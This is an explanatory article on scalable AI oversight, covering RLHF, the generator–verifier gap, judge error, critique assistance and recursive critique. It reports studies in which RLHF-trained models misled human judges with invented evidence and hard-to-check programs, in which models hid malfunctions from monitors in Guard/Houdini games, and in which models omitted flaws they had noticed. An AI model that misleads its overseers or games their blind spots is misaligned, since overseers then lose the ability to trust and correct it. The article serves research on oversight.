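# How AI Oversight Methods Depend on Judging Being Easier Than Doing

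## What it means for judging to be easier than doing

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and correcting the system when it goes wrong. Much of this happens during training, when people, or models used in their place, judge the system's outputs and training makes the outputs they approve of more likely. This works well enough while the judges can tell good work from bad, but it stops working when AI systems write proofs, programs or research that the people in charge could not have written and may not be able to assess. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the general approach as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

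Most proposals of this kind assume that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly, for "many tasks" rather than all. In these proposals, the *generator* is the person or system that produces an answer, plan or other piece of work, and the *verifier*, or judge, is the person or system that assesses it. The *overseer* is the person, weaker model, or person with AI help whose judgments train or check a system.

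A householder who cannot fix a leaking tap can still see whether it drips after the plumber leaves. Here the plumber is the generator and the householder is the verifier. The *generator–verifier gap* is how much easier it is for an agent of a given ability to judge work on a task than to produce it. The householder's gap is wide when checking for drips, but it nearly disappears when judging whether the joint behind the wall will last ten years, because that takes most of what a plumber knows.

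Sudoku is a clearer example, from computing, of a task that is easier to check than to do. The solver must complete a partly filled nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Checking a completed grid means inspecting the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed digits are unchanged. Completing the grid requires a search through many possibilities, since 50 empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, or about 5 × 10^47. A practised solver rules out nearly all of these by logic, but she still has to find the deductions.

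*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who has a verifier also has a kind of generator, because they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The gap between judging and doing is then the effort the search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether some method can always avoid this search when solutions are quick to check. Most specialists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Most work, unlike a sudoku, also has no exact check. With an approximate judge, the same procedure raises the expected quality of what passes but guarantees nothing about any single item.

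The gap can also be zero or negative. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as computing it. A bare yes-or-no question is similar, since judging whether "yes" is right amounts to answering the question. Wei's examples of a negative gap include a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test on a population.

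### Senses of "easier"

Judging can be easier than doing in several ways, which often but don't always occur together. It may take less labour, even for someone who could do either job. Most sudoku players can solve a puzzle, but they can check a finished one faster. Judging may also take less skill. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson can't easily check whether it stores passwords safely, however. Finally, judging may take fewer insights. A mathematician who would never have found the key step of a proof can often follow it once it is written down, even if following it takes her a month.

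The distinction matters because overseers have different limits. Judging only has to take less labour than doing if the overseer lacks time, but it has to take less skill or fewer insights if the overseer could not do the task in any amount of time.

In machine learning, judging can also be easier than doing in the sense that it is easier to learn. A neural network has to learn both from examples, and the judging function may be simpler, so that it needs fewer of them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain a difference between two ways of training a model to write summaries. Given a set of comparisons between pairs of summaries, developers can train the generator on them directly, or they can train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments to score outputs, and have it rank fresh samples from the generator for further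 training. The second method produced better summaries, by about 10 to 12 points of win rate in the runs that varied the amount of data, even though the reward model had seen only the same comparisons and so added no information.

If training benefits because judging is simpler than writing, the benefit should disappear when judging is no longer simpler. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing hardly more complex than scoring, and the benefit fell to about one point. They also scored summaries by how closely their wording followed a reference text. A good scorer then has to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can copy it out, so judging is no simpler than writing. In this case the benefit vanished. These were small models on one task, with another language model deciding the win rates in most of the comparisons, and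 Swamy and colleagues claim only that this explanation survived their attempts to refute it better than its rivals did. Still, the results are unusually direct evidence that the gap between judging and doing affects how well training works.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a verifier while its probability of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. Its example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is simple to check but can be very hard to find.

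The gap between judging and doing can vary for the same task, depending on the agent and what it has learned so far. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a non-existent disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm the right answer before they could supply it. With more training the gap usually closed, though one small model kept it to the end. Training on unrelated facts opened it again, because the ability to supply the answers decayed faster than the ability to confirm them. The gap also depends on the mistakes a judge has to catch. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

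### The capability gap

The *capability gap* is how much more capable the supervised system is than its overseer. It compares two agents, whereas the generator–verifier gap compares two activities of one agent. A ten-year-old can check a sudoku champion's grid without error, despite a large capability gap. Two equally good economists have no capability gap, but neither can tell today whether the other's forecast for 2050 is right.

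Oversight depends on how the two quantities compare: a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system only where the advantage of judging outweighs the difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a way to put numbers on this. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop or catch an opponent, the "Houdini". Each model received one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

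1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues model skill at the game as rising linearly with general ability between a floor, where a model is too weak to play at all, and a ceiling, where it has nothing left to learn. Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that any given model rates 200 points higher as a Guard than as a Houdini. Those 200 points represent the generator–verifier gap. Against a Houdini with 100 more points of general ability, the Guard is still 100 points ahead in the game and wins 64% of the time. It wins 50% of the time at a capability gap of 200 points and 36% at 300.

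In the actual games the two lines had different slopes, so the Guard's advantage changes as models improve. In one game, the Houdini had to hide a malfunction in a computer program. Guards started well ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis barely passed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. But Houdinis gained more from each point of general ability, so the Guards' lead shrinks as both sides improve. In another game, the Guard judged a debate between two models. On one set of questions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. These measurements are rough. General ability came from a public ranking based on users' votes, and Engels and colleagues say that the hidden malfunctions were often obvious to humans.

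In an Alignment Forum post on supervising more capable systems, Ansh Radhakrishnan doubts that a task's difficulty determines whether people can do it, only evaluate it, or do neither. He suggests that designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as AI safety research, and that people may be better at judging it simply because they have put more work into the field.

### Random and systematic error

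How useful a given advantage is depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. *Random errors* follow no pattern and average out over many judgments, but *systematic errors* recur on the same kind of work, so a system can learn to produce work that causes them.

Take random error first, and a judge who picks the better of two drafts. Each draft is good half the time, independently of the other. A quarter of the time both are good, and any choice is fine. A quarter of the time both are bad, and no choice helps. In the remaining half the drafts differ, and the judge picks the good one with probability p. The chosen draft is therefore good with probability

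0.25 + 0.5p.

A judge who guesses (p = 0.5) gets a good draft 50% of the time, the same as picking one without reading it. A judge with p = 0.9 gets one 70% of the time, and a perfect judge 75%. Each increase of 0.1 in p raises the chance of getting a good draft by 5 percentage points. Combining the votes of several mediocre judges can also improve accuracy. If eleven people each have p = 0.7 and err independently, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time.

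Choosing among many candidates follows the same rule, as long as the errors stay random. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When the judge picked the best of 4,096 candidates, it achieved 50.2% of the improvement a perfect judge would have achieved, roughly matching the correlation.

Now suppose the judge is excellent on nearly everything, but 1% of drafts have a flaw that makes them *more* convincing than any good draft. A summary that oversells its findings might do this, or a proof that hides its one false step. With two drafts to choose from, the judge picks a flawed one about 2% of the time, which most people would accept. With 100 drafts, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the judge picks a flawed draft whenever there is one. With 1,000 drafts, it is practically certain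 to pick one. Searching through more drafts helped the noisy judge, but it makes this judge's choices worse. Using eleven judges with the same blind spot wouldn't help, because they would all vote the same way.

Training a model against a judge is like choosing from a very large pile of drafts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that training for human approval concentrates a system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, raises the similar worry that a trained system might steer people toward the questions they get wrong, even if these are only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet. Sampling more human judgments reduces noise but does not address this problem.

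Systematic error can occur without any deception by the generator. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point to the ordinary biases of human evaluators as a source. Models also have biases when they judge answers. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer to one of the invented facts, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one.

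Oversight methods can therefore get worse in two ways. In *graceful degradation*, results worsen in step with the shrinking gap, and the overseer can see it. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of good drafts falls from 70% to 55%, and judges who err at random also disagree with one another more often, which is a warning. In *outright failure*, the method passes a point beyond which it rewards wrong work or gives no usable signal, often without a visible sign. This happens with the judge of the 100 drafts, who is most impressed when the work is bad. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the corresponding outcomes in safety research. A team may fail to find a way to make the next system safe and know it, or may fail while confident that it has succeeded. They consider the confident failure dangerous even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

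### Testing oversight where the answer is known

To find out which kind of error they face, researchers need tasks where someone knows the right answer. In the standard design, called sandwiching, non-experts answer questions or judge answers with help from a model that knows more than they do. Experts then grade the results, or researchers check them against an answer key. The experts may not help before then, so the non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human.

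In an early experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions on specialised subjects and questions about a long story they had only five minutes to consult. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The samples were small, with 100 questions and five participants per task, and one of the five was excluded from each group for scoring higher unaided than the model did. The design required this exclusion because it needs judges who are weaker than the system at the task. The exclusion also illustrates how narrow the range of usable conditions was in 2022, because the model had to know more than the participants but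 still make enough mistakes for their judgment to matter.

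## Learning from human preferences instead of demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, a model is given examples of people doing a task and trained to be more likely to do what they did. For a language model, this usually means adjusting the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word in texts that people wrote. Nobody has to judge the model's work, but the examples have to come from people who can do the task.

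In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model attempts a task, people say which attempts they prefer, and training makes attempts like those more likely. If judging is easier than doing, people can use RLHF to train a model on tasks they cannot do themselves. Later sections cover critiques, decomposition and debate, which are largely ways to improve the judgments used in this kind of training.

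### How the training works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. One of their examples was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Few people could produce a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it is unclear what formula would reward one. But anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

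The training repeats three steps. In the first, the robot moves about, and a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of it. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

In the second step, a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a number, r, and the *Bradley–Terry* formula turns the numbers for clips A and B into a probability that the person prefers A:

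1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Elo formula for chess ratings on a different scale. If the two clips have the same reward, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 88% if higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%. Without this allowance, a few mistakes on obvious pairs could badly distort the rewards.

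In the third step, reinforcement learning changes the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted reward. The robot tries variations, and the algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. The person never has to work out which joint movements made a flip succeed.

Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, so this result doesn't show how well outsiders can teach. But contractors did most of the judging on eight standard robotics tasks, and 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match training on the task's true score.

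The method did worse where judging was hard. On the Atari game Q*bert, the system did not learn to get past the first level from 5,500 human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing to watch. When they replaced the people with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher score, the system eventually played about as well as one trained on the score itself. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, which suggests that the human judging was the problem, though they made only one run with human judges.

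The timing of the judgments matters too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what makes play good. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally continued indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training lets the judge see such behaviour and rate it lower.

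### Summaries that people prefer to their own

The best-known early use of RLHF on language is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to their own posts, and the models were first trained to imitate these summaries as demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues then hired people to compare pairs of summaries and used the resulting 64,832 comparisons for RLHF.

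"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives three reasons why imitation falls short. Imitation training doesn't distinguish between choosing a different synonym and inventing a fact, since both depart from the human text. It also teaches the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. Finally, a model trained only to continue human text can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

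The 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model wrote summaries that the judges preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. A model that imitated the users perfectly would score 50%, so the RLHF model had surpassed the people who supplied the demonstrations.

Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Adjusting for length lowers their scores by about 5 percentage points, but a larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time.

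The result is weaker evidence than it may seem that judging is easier than doing. The imitation models learned from summaries that unpaid Reddit users had written casually, while the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of work by paid, trained judges. A fair test would have been to pay the same people to spend the same hours writing good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have cost too much. Their experiment shows that careful judgments can improve on casual demonstrations, but not how much of the improvement is due to the care.

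They also had to limit how far the training went. In the third step, the model's reward for a summary was the reward model's score minus a penalty:

β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the imitation model).

If training makes a summary 100 times as likely as it was under the imitation model, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6. With β = 0.05, the value in the final runs, the penalty is 0.23. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened it in tests with an earlier reward model, the summaries at first improved and then got worse, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

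### The assumption and its exception

A year after the backflip, Leike and colleagues stated the general assumption behind this approach, which is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" (their Assumption 2). A person can judge the outcome of a game of Go by knowing only who won, but to demonstrate good play she needs to know which moves lead to winning. Working that out is called credit assignment. Leike and colleagues argue that demonstrations leave it to the user, and so rarely produce a system much better than the user. With RLHF, the learning algorithm handles this problem instead. For outcomes too complex for people to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which systems trained this way help people judge the next system.

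They also note that the assumption fails when a task has very few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is plausible for an honest explanation of a right answer, as when a student follows a proof that she could not have found. It is less clear for a wrong answer, since the system may have learned to write explanations that hide the mistake. A later experiment with human judges, described below, is directly relevant to this case.

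### Testing whether the gap explains the benefit

The assumption is about people, but Swamy and colleagues, whose main results appeared in the previous section, study what happens after people have given their comparisons. They call training the generator directly on the comparisons *offline* and training it through a reward model *online*.

They begin with a proof that, under ideal conditions, the two give the same result. Any language model π can also serve as a reward model, if the reward for a text y is the logarithm of the probability that π gives it:

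r(y) = log π(y).

Suppose the available reward models are exactly those of this form. The one that best fits the comparisons is then r(y) = log π(y) for some language model π. Offline training fits the same formula to the same comparisons, so it also finds π. Online training uses this reward model to search for the generator with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for varied outputs. That generator gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which equals π(y), so online training also arrives at π.

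The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but it holds for any amount of data. A second theorem extends the result to training that penalizes moving away from a starting model, and it also assumes that the ideal generator is among those available.

Real training does not work this way. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models called Pythia on the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. The reward model started from the same trained network as the generator, with one layer added. For each post, the online version generated 25 summaries and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new comparison for training the generator. Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher, even though everything else, including the training algorithm, stayed the same.

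Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Online training kept its advantage when both versions took the same number of steps, so the advantage doesn't come simply from more training. If the fresh samples themselves made learning easier, more of them should help more, but nearly tripling the number of posts for online training hardly changed the result.

The remaining explanation is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Online training can therefore find a simple reward model first and then search only the generators that are best according to some simple reward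 model, while offline training has to search all possible generators.

The two tests in the previous section, in which judging is about as complex as writing, support this explanation. In the test with two-word summaries, the advantage fell to about 1 point. The language model GPT-4o supplied all the preferences in that test, so it involved no human judgment. The other test compared wording with a reference text using ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of the reference appear in the same order. Online training brought no gain there, but a second round of offline training still raised the score slightly, so the generator had not reached its limit.

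A further prediction is that, with enough comparisons, offline training should learn everything there is to know about good summaries, and the advantage of a reward model should vanish. Swamy and colleagues found that the advantage stayed about the same across the amounts of data they could examine. They conclude that this task would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

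These experiments compare online with offline training on the same preferences, not preferences with demonstrations. Part of the argument still applies to demonstrations, because a learner can use them to infer a reward as well as copy them. An expert driver's route, for example, may be easier to explain by a few preferences about time and safety than by a rule for every junction. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers such a reward from demonstrations and then optimises it, and Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which methods of this kind beat plain imitation. They also prove that one method of training a model to favour human demonstrations over its own samples makes, on average, exactly the same updates as imitation. Drawing new samples is therefore not enough, and the benefit has to come from learning something simpler than the behaviour itself.

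Swamy and colleagues measured how easily a network learns from judgments that people had already made. Their experiments cannot show whether people judge more accurately or with less effort than they demonstrate, because that depends on the labour and skill of the people involved. A network could easily learn a reward function from correct labels even if people were unable to supply those labels.

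### What random error costs

Judges who make random errors can still train a good reward model, but they need more comparisons to do it. Suppose that a judge prefers the better of two answers with probability p. Count each correct choice as +1 and each mistake as −1. The average choice is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is 0.8 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time. The reward model has to detect this average through the noise of individual choices. The noise in the average of n choices is at most 1/√n. To keep it small in comparison with 2p − 1, n has to grow in proportion to

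1 / (2p − 1)².

This comes to about 1.6 for the judge who is right 90% of the time and 25 for the one who is right 60% of the time, so the second judge has to make 16 times as many comparisons as the first. A judge who is right 55% of the time has to make 64 times as many as the first, and one who is right 51% of the time has to make 1,600 times as many. At 50%, no number of comparisons is enough. If anything, the rule understates the difference, since an accurate judge's choices also vary less.

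Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a result that leads to the same rule. It uses the curve that relates the difference in reward between two options to the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the curve's lowest slope is α, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/α² is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, other things being equal. Randomly reversing each of the judge's choices with probability 1 − p multiplies the slope by 2p − 1, so the number of comparisons that guarantees such a policy rises by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)².

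Wang and colleagues show that comparisons can also leave the best policy undetermined when the judge's choices have no randomness. If she always prefers A to B and B to C, her choices don't reveal whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. If she sometimes chose B over A but never C over B, her choices would reveal that she sees a smaller difference between A and B than between B and C.

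When judgments are cheap, it is easy to collect enough of them to make up for random errors. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of game clips took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. If those judges were right 90% of the time, judges who were right 60% of the time would need to make 80,000 comparisons to provide the same information, at a cost of about $580. The same 16-fold increase is a more serious problem when each comparison takes a mathematician a week.

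It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between judges is random. In the summarisation project, two judges picked the same summary 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each judge had differed from the researchers independently of the other judges, the vote would have raised agreement to about 81%. Part of the shortfall must come from the researchers' own inconsistency, but judges may also share tastes or mistakes that voting cannot remove.

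### When training finds the judge's blind spots

A reward model learns the judges' systematic errors, and it can have biases of its own. The reward model for summaries, for instance, was biased toward longer ones. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time.

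The clearest evidence that RLHF can exploit such errors in people, not just in reward models, comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks and had people judge the results before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. After RLHF, judges approved the models' work more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although its accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6%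 to 47.9%.

The first task asks for a choice between two answers, which is the exception that Leike and colleagues described, and it applies their remedy by also requiring an explanation. In this experiment the remedy made things worse. With one of the reward models, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF, which is worse than chance. The models had learned to select supporting passages, invent evidence that sounded authoritative, and argue consistently for the wrong answer, whereas before RLHF they had often contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones passed the tests that people tend to write. One wrong program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

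The judges were not careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF than before. The work was also within human ability, because people with no time limit had written the answer key. The judges lacked time more than skill, but Wen and colleagues did not test how far more time or greater expertise would have helped. The reward for programs was also artificial, because a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests. Passing those tests predicted the judges' verdicts nearly as well as one judge's verdicts predicted another's, but rewarding it encourages programs that only just pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the work improved and misled people far less when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

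### At a zero gap

When judging is no easier than doing, the usefulness of RLHF depends on whether the overseer can do the task. If she can, as with adding two very long numbers, her judgments are still sound. But checking an answer takes as long as producing one, and comparing two answers may mean checking both, so she might as well provide demonstrations. The reward model may also lose its value, since it added little or nothing in the two tests where Swamy and colleagues eliminated the difference in difficulty between judging and doing.

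If the gap is zero and she cannot do the task, she cannot judge it either. Her accuracy falls toward 50%, and the number of comparisons she would need grows without limit. As long as her errors are random, the method degrades gracefully, because the developers can see that the reward model fails to predict the judges' choices. If the errors are systematic, the judges agree, the reward model fits their choices well, and approval goes up. Wen and colleagues point out that the developers' spot checks may not reveal the problem, because the same work can mislead the developers too. The developers can still set a heavy penalty for moving away from the imitation model, which limits the damage but also keeps the system close to what its demonstrators could already do.

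## Giving the human judge AI-written critiques

A judge who misses a flaw when reading a whole answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. In *critique assistance*, a model reads the answer and describes any apparent flaws, and the judge decides whether the criticisms are sound. Developers can then train on her judgment as they would if she had worked unaided.

Suppose a system sorts 30 words alphabetically but swaps two neighbours. To check the list, the judge has to compare 29 pairs of neighbouring words. If a critique names the two swapped words, she has to compare only those. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the harder example of a 50-page proof. It may be infeasible to confirm that the whole proof is valid, but still practical to check whether one disputed step follows from the step before.

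AI-written critiques help the judge only if the model finds the flaws and reports the ones it finds, and if confirming a reported flaw is easier for the judge than finding it. Neither condition is guaranteed. For instance, the model may object to the economic effects of a plan for dealing with climate change. Judging that objection may require forecasting how the climate will affect the economy, which is no easier than judging the plan.

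### Flaws in summaries

That example comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran the first large test of the method at OpenAI. They trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written. In one of these critiques, the writer objected that a summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game. Other people then read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight critiques by the model.

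People given AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They did not save any time.

The extra flaws would mean little if people simply accepted whatever the model suggested, so Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from assisted readers valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted readers. The critiques therefore helped, but assisted readers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since people needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, and the gain may not carry over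 to work that people cannot judge at all.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect flaws that they did not put into words. They compared two ways of choosing between two model-written summaries. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. The estimates led to better choices, by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. On artificial tasks, the estimates did better on a logic problem, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. They also note that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and raise its estimate without detecting any particular flaw to report.

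Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can sometimes see that a model noticed a flaw it did not report. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth in its reasoning over contradictory figures in a word problem, but did not mention the contradiction in its final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) measured how often this happens when people ask for recommendations based on a false premise. Across seven models, the final answer left out the problem in 27% of the cases where the reasoning had identified it. For one group of errors, the figure was 73%. A model asked to look for flaws might report more of them, but these results show that a model can detect a flaw without reporting it.

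### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to review computer code. This training raises the original problem again, because people have to judge the critiques that CriticGPT learns from. They may not be able to tell whether an obscure objection is right, or notice that a critique has missed something important.

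McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by having contractors insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew what a good critique should mention, the critiques were easier to judge than they would be in real use. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

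CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, and so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, though they sometimes didn't know a particular software library. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But a person had already caught these errors, so the comparison doesn't show how well the critic finds errors that people overlook.

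McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in 6% of them. Some of this difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

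The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, though more than reviewers without help. The assisted reviewers often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own.

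McAleese and colleagues did not test whether giving reviewers AI-written critiques produces a better model, because training models with and without assisted reviewers would have been too expensive. They warn that critics could remove some human biases while introducing new, systematic ones, which RLHF can exploit.

### When help persuades

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned an unreliable chat model instead of reading its critiques. The best methods they found again turned a hard judgment into an easier one. For questions about a long story, participants asked the model to quote the relevant passage and then looked it up. For exam questions, some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to spot inconsistencies.

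Participants' average accuracy on the exam questions rose from 57% to 75%, but their average confidence rose more, from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When their combined votes gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false statements because they knew too little about the subject to check them. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which methods worked, but someone overseeing a system more capable than any expert would not have those answers.

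How a model presents its help makes a difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. For these sentences, Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output.

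People who saw only the search results and selected quotations improved from 71% to 79% accuracy on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not get worse on those it had judged wrongly. People who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, even when warned that the output might be misleading. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, so adding the reasoning and verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

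By a later round, people had gained experience, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. These sentences were a severe test because the fact-checker was wrong on so many of them, but the result is still relevant to critiques, which also give a verdict with reasons. A critique is safer when it also points to evidence that the judge can check herself.

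### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, another model could critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each step. First, two people answer a question. A critic reads both answers, explains what is right and wrong with them, and gives her own answer. At the second level, someone does the same with two such critiques, and at the third level, with two critiques of critiques.

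When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose with each level of critique. On school mathematics, it rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the third level. On an English exam, the corresponding figures were 49%, 58%, 61% and 67%. People were also more confident at the higher levels and usually took less time.

Some improvement is likely at higher levels, because people there can read all the earlier work. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that required about the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among first-level critiques by 4.0 percentage points in mathematics and 2.6 points on visual puzzles, but by about 1 point or less on the other three tests. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. When effort is equal, the evidence that the second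 level is easier is therefore weak. Third-level critiques beat a vote among second-level critiques by 4.2 and 2.6 points on the two tests tried.

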